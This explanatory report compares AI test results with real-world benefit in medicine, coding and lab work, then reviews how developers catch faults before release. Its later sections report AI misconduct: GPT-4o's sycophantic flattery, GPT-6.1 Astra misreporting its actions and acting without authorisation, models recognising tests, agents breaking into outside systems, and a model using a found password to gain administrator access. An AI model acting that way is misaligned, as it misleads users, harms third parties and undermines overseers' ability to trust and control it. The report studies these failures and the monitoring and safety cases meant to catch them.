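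Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three reasons why the sepsis model did worse in real use than in testing. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Its predictions had been compared with labels that weren't based on clinical criteria, and its accuracy didn't transfer well between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validation.

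Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This time the field results roughly matched those from Epic's own tests, which were 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same hospitals.

Most of the new model's alarms were still false, because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the alarm set to catch 60% of them, it also went off for 17% of the other patients. The share of flagged patients who really had sepsis was therefore

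$$\frac{0.60\times41}{0.60\times41+0.17\times959}\approx13\%$$

Nurses and doctors also need alerts at the right time. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one real case. Hospitals may switch off a system that sends too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused alerts from the model's first version in April 2020, when nurses complained about their number during the first wave of COVID-19. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but even correct alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched.

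Google had a different problem with software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. The software had matched specialists' accuracy in the laboratory. In 2020, the company's researchers described its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses couldn't always darken the room, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose photos failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. A laboratory test on clear photographs gives little indication of how often this will happen.

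### When the user is part of the system

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations. Each person had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use.

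| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. They often left out important symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. The team also ran the test with simulated users, played by a language model. These did better than real users, so a developer who tests only with simulated users could miss the problem.

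Users with more training may lose less of a model's test performance. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students using a language model found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of written cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical students know more than untrained users about which facts matter, but the two trials also used different models and cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training.

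### Better notes, similar recoveries

The most thorough clinical evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers there, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, use a tool called AI Consult. In its first version, they had to click a button to ask a language model for feedback.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%, presumably in some cases because no change was needed. More worryingly, 115 cases contained harmful advice, and in 67 of them it ended up in the final notes.

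Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checks every visit in the background and interrupts only for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version, which used GPT-4o. According to independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The drop in treatment errors was larger, 22%, when GPT-4.1 graded the visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

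Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

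The tool did improve the clinicians' work. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes. But treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and recovery depends partly on things that happen outside the clinic. The clinicians also didn't always follow the advice. In a review of 1,000 serious alerts, experts rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial's results make a large benefit to patients unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

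### Do coding tools save time?

Developers can misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature projects they had known for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

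Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this is like taking 119 minutes and believing it took 80.

An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The most obvious difference is that METR's developers were working on their own projects. They already knew the code and its unwritten rules, while a model could use only what was in the files and the prompt.

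A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), also fits this explanation. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was about 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the only reason for the difference.

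Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The estimates probably understate the benefit, because 30 to 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part at all, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off.

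Studies that are easier to run give larger estimates, which are harder to trust. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven METR staff ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR's *Featured Research* also summarises a survey in which 349 technical workers estimated that the value of their work had changed by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. The survey separates value from speed because, as METR (2026) explains, a tool that cuts a ten-hour job to one hour seems to save nine hours, but the job may never have been worth ten hours of anyone's time.

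### Passing the tests, failing the review

Missing context also helps explain why a model can solve coding benchmark problems but write code that a project's maintainers won't accept. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

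In a METR study, reviewers rejected about half of the model-written patches that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be. For this adjustment, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers would have merged only 68% of these. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their automatic test scores.

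Some rejected patches solved the problem but ignored the project's style or standards. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the bug at all. METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of better work, because each had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. But the result does mean that a patch that passes the benchmark can still need a lot of work from someone else.

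### More code than people can check

That extra work falls on people later in the process. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review) per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier level.

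This is one of the clearest cases of a result from real work meeting an ambitious target, although AI may not account for all of it. When He and colleagues compared developers within the same months, to remove changes that affected everyone, they estimated an effect of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. The company placed no limit on how much AI its staff could use, so other companies may gain less.

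The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. But each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss problems that take longer to appear.

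*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code reaches users. It studies more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Level compared with no AI tools |
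|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one, $X$, with human effort, $H$. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the result of one stage is

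$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

When $X$ and $H$ are both 1, $Y$ is 1. Doubling the code raises $Y$ to 1.21, but ten times as much code raises it only to 1.26. No amount of code can raise it much further unless people also put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work.

Even released software may go unused. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the benefit could be larger.

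### At the laboratory bench

Physical work requires skills that a written test can't measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Half could use the internet and leading language models from mid-2025, while the other half could use only the internet.

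The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't detect a modest effect. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

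Models made a much clearer difference on computer-based biology tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they raised novices' accuracy on such tests from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies had different participants and tasks, but the contrast is a good reason not to infer laboratory results from written answers.

### Small errors in long tasks

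Hong and colleagues' trial also shows how success rates fall when a job has several parts. More than half of each group grew cells, one of the three core tasks, but very few people completed all three. A model's success rate also falls over many steps, because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as they do for the tokens of a long answer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}\approx0.37$), if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

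A model would need to get 99.99% of its steps right to finish 99% of 100-step tasks. A benchmark of short questions barely distinguishes 99% from 99.99% accuracy, but over 100 steps that difference determines whether someone can leave the model to work unsupervised.

Both assumptions can make this estimate too pessimistic. If the model corrects nine out of ten errors, its chance of finishing rises from 37% to about 90%. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose the model makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, but makes errors on 10% of the steps in the remaining task. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model finishes about 90% of the tasks.

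METR's time horizons show how much a demand for reliability costs in practice. Besides the 50% horizon, METR estimates an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. These are METR's first estimates for two models from late 2025, which it has since revised:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

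Opus 4.5 looks far ahead on the 50% horizon, but the two models' 80% horizons are practically equal. If Opus had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The actual figure is much lower because the model failed some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones. A rough extrapolation of METR's curve puts its 95% horizon at about two minutes. The 50% horizon may be useful to a company that can check every result and discard the failures. If nobody checks, even the 80% horizon is too generous, since the model still fails one in five tasks of that length.

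### Is the gap narrowing?

Models are becoming more useful in real work, but the gap between their test results and their practical benefit isn't necessarily closing. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. Over the same generations of tools, the effect on commits grew from about 40% to 180%. The tools now lead to more software releases, but a smaller share of the gain in coding reaches release.

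METR's review of patches provides similar but weak evidence of a widening gap. Models' scores on the automatic tests rose about 10 points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers would accept their work. But the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at the best models of their time.

Two other results are more encouraging. The developers in METR's studies went from a measured slowdown to a likely speedup, and Epic's second sepsis model did about as well in other hospitals as in the company's own tests. It is too early to tell in primary care and laboratory work, because Hong and colleagues' trial and the Kenyan trial both ended in the summer of 2025, and the models available now are considerably stronger.

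Better models should make fewer outright mistakes and may need less help from the user. But they won't remove the bottleneck of people's time unless AI also takes over part of the checking. The company in He and colleagues' study has already handed some of its checking to AI. It is not yet known whether automated reviewers catch as many serious faults as the people they replaced, because the study counted reversed changes and follow-up fixes but had no data on outages or long-term maintenance.

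## What can developers catch before release, and what slips through?

Developers check a model for faults between training and release, but these checks mostly catch faults that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of problems that their checks missed. OpenAI has also held back a model because of what its checks found.

A regression test runs the same tasks on the new and old versions to check whether anything got worse. Private held-out tests use questions that the developer keeps out of the training data. Experts also use the model, which can reveal problems that no test covers. Outside organisations may look for dangerous abilities or deception. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong.

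Some of the checks developers run before release can't block a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in spring 2025, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while the company measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

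The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

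$$r=(1-w)\,r_\text{main}+w\,r_\text{users}$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the user signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns a higher total as long as $w$, the weight on the user signal, is below one third. If $w$ starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but after both the flattering answer scores 0.72 to the honest answer's 0.68. Testing the changes separately would miss this. OpenAI gives neither the weights nor a comparison with one change left out, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

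The update had generally scored well on fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some people the new version and others the old one. But the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

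None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and testers may say much the same about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI could have turned the complaint into a test, for instance by counting how often the old and new versions agreed with a user who was plainly wrong.

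By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial for some launches.

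### A sound model on faulty servers

A model can pass every test and still give bad answers because of the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the company's Claude models:

| Fault | Began in 2025 | Effect | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
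| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug in the step that picks the next token | 25–26 August | The likeliest token could drop out | 4 September |

A workaround for an earlier problem had hidden the compiler bug. Some calculations ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so different parts of the software could get different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared. Engineers worked around one case of this in December 2024. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the second bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

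Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults were also rare at first, with the routing error affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the affected answers had scored 10 points lower on a 500-question test, the average would have fallen by 0.08 points, far less than the margin of error. Even in the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

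The harm was spread much less evenly across users, because once a request reached the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic normally tries changes on a small "canary" group of users first. This helps when a fault appears soon after a change, but the routing error stayed small for more than three weeks. It spread after engineers made a routine adjustment to how they distributed traffic on 29 August, and they didn't immediately connect the new complaints with it. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

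A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the underlying model. In one, Anthropic deliberately made the model reason less by default, then reversed the change after users objected. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour, but a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

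The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm, but Anthropic ran broader evaluations after release, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. Unlike the routing error, this fault could have been found before launch with an existing kind of test. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions.

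### A release stopped in time

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to do things users hadn't authorised, without asking first.

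The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks, so it would have scored better on a test that measured only completion. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to stopping early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", but that it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

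This is the clearest case here of the checks working. OpenAI measured the behaviour, compared it with the previous model and stopped a launch because of the result, as it had promised to do after GPT-4o. OpenAI released no failure rates with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have met the same standard.

### When a model recognises the test

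Tests of behaviour are useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. It may not if it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

To see why this matters, suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of ordinary cases but always behaves well in the share $a$ of tests that it recognises. The test will show a rate of

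$$(1-a)\,m$$

If $m$ is 10%, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8% when the model recognises 2% of tests and 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%. The measured rate falls by about a fifth, even though the model behaves the same in real use. This is the worst case because it assumes the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, whereas a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

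According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed substantially more recognition of tests. The model may be more honest, or it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Counting mentions of tests in its written reasoning can also underestimate how often it recognises them, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

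Bad test results are easier to trust than good ones, because a model that hides misbehaviour during tests looks safer than it is. This kind of evaluation awareness could explain why some other model did well, but not why GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor.

### Stopping before the model is finished

Checks on a finished model come too late if the model can do damage during training or testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, before any release decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter security requirements.

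On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since resumed, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training should have no live internet access. The company has also built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

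Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new base model for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company said in its October stock-market filing that it did so to better protect the model's parameters and other intellectual property from theft. The delay was a security measure, unlike the halts and rollbacks engineers use when the loss diverges.

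The filing also shows that testing itself can be dangerous. Anthropic and an outside partner ran cybersecurity tests in an environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Four models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests, so it also learned less about its models.

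### A written argument before the run continues

OpenAI wants developers to justify a risky training run before continuing it, as well as test the model afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that every frontier reinforcement-learning run should require structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

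The safety argument for a training run has to cover three things: how training discourages bad behaviour, how the surrounding systems contain the model, and how staff would notice if both failed. For example, developers should repair tasks that reward cheating and attack their own test environments to find gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they should track evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, and set blocking thresholds for it. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to hide reasoning that human monitors need to read.

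The proposal also includes checks on the people making the decision. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a member of another team must write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the argument should trigger plans to pause every affected run.

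The dissenting report and the individual vetoes address what went wrong with GPT-4o, when a few testers had doubts but no power to stop the launch. Still, the reviewers are senior people at a company that loses money when training stops. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Under OpenAI's guidelines, internal oversight bodies and auditors have access to the case, but the company's own leaders hold the veto.

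A more basic objection is that a safety case can be no better than its evidence. Aircraft engineers can draw on long experience with similar machines, but a new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. OpenAI acknowledges this and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Good test results are also weaker evidence if the model recognises the tests. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, although OpenAI has since described separate safety reviews before internal use and public release.

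Developers who prepare such cases also bear costs that their competitors may avoid. Wallstreetcn expects longer training and higher compliance costs. OpenAI later called for common standards so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage, but didn't say how to enforce them. It proposed basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, so a loss of 0.88 gives a perplexity of about 2.4. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

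### What only real use reveals

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test. A rare failure can be missing from a test just as a rare input can be missing from the training data. If none appears in $n$ independent conversations, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A model that completes 10,000 test conversations without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o rollback. If each had one conversation a week, that rate would produce 150,000 failures a week. Releasing the model to 1% of users first would produce about 1,500 in a week, which is enough to notice if someone recognises them as failures.

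Other problems depend on conditions that a test doesn't reproduce. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, and its routing error spread because traffic later changed. People also find new uses for a product that testers didn't know to check. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier.

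Monitoring works best when a fault affects many people at once. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days of completing the rollout, whereas Anthropic began investigating complaints only in late August, though they had started early that month. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback.

Automated monitoring can find actions that users never see. OpenAI's system checks models' internal activations at every token and passes suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine what the model did. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models. User ratings are easier to collect but are a poor way to find harm that users enjoy, since people who like being flattered have no reason to complain.
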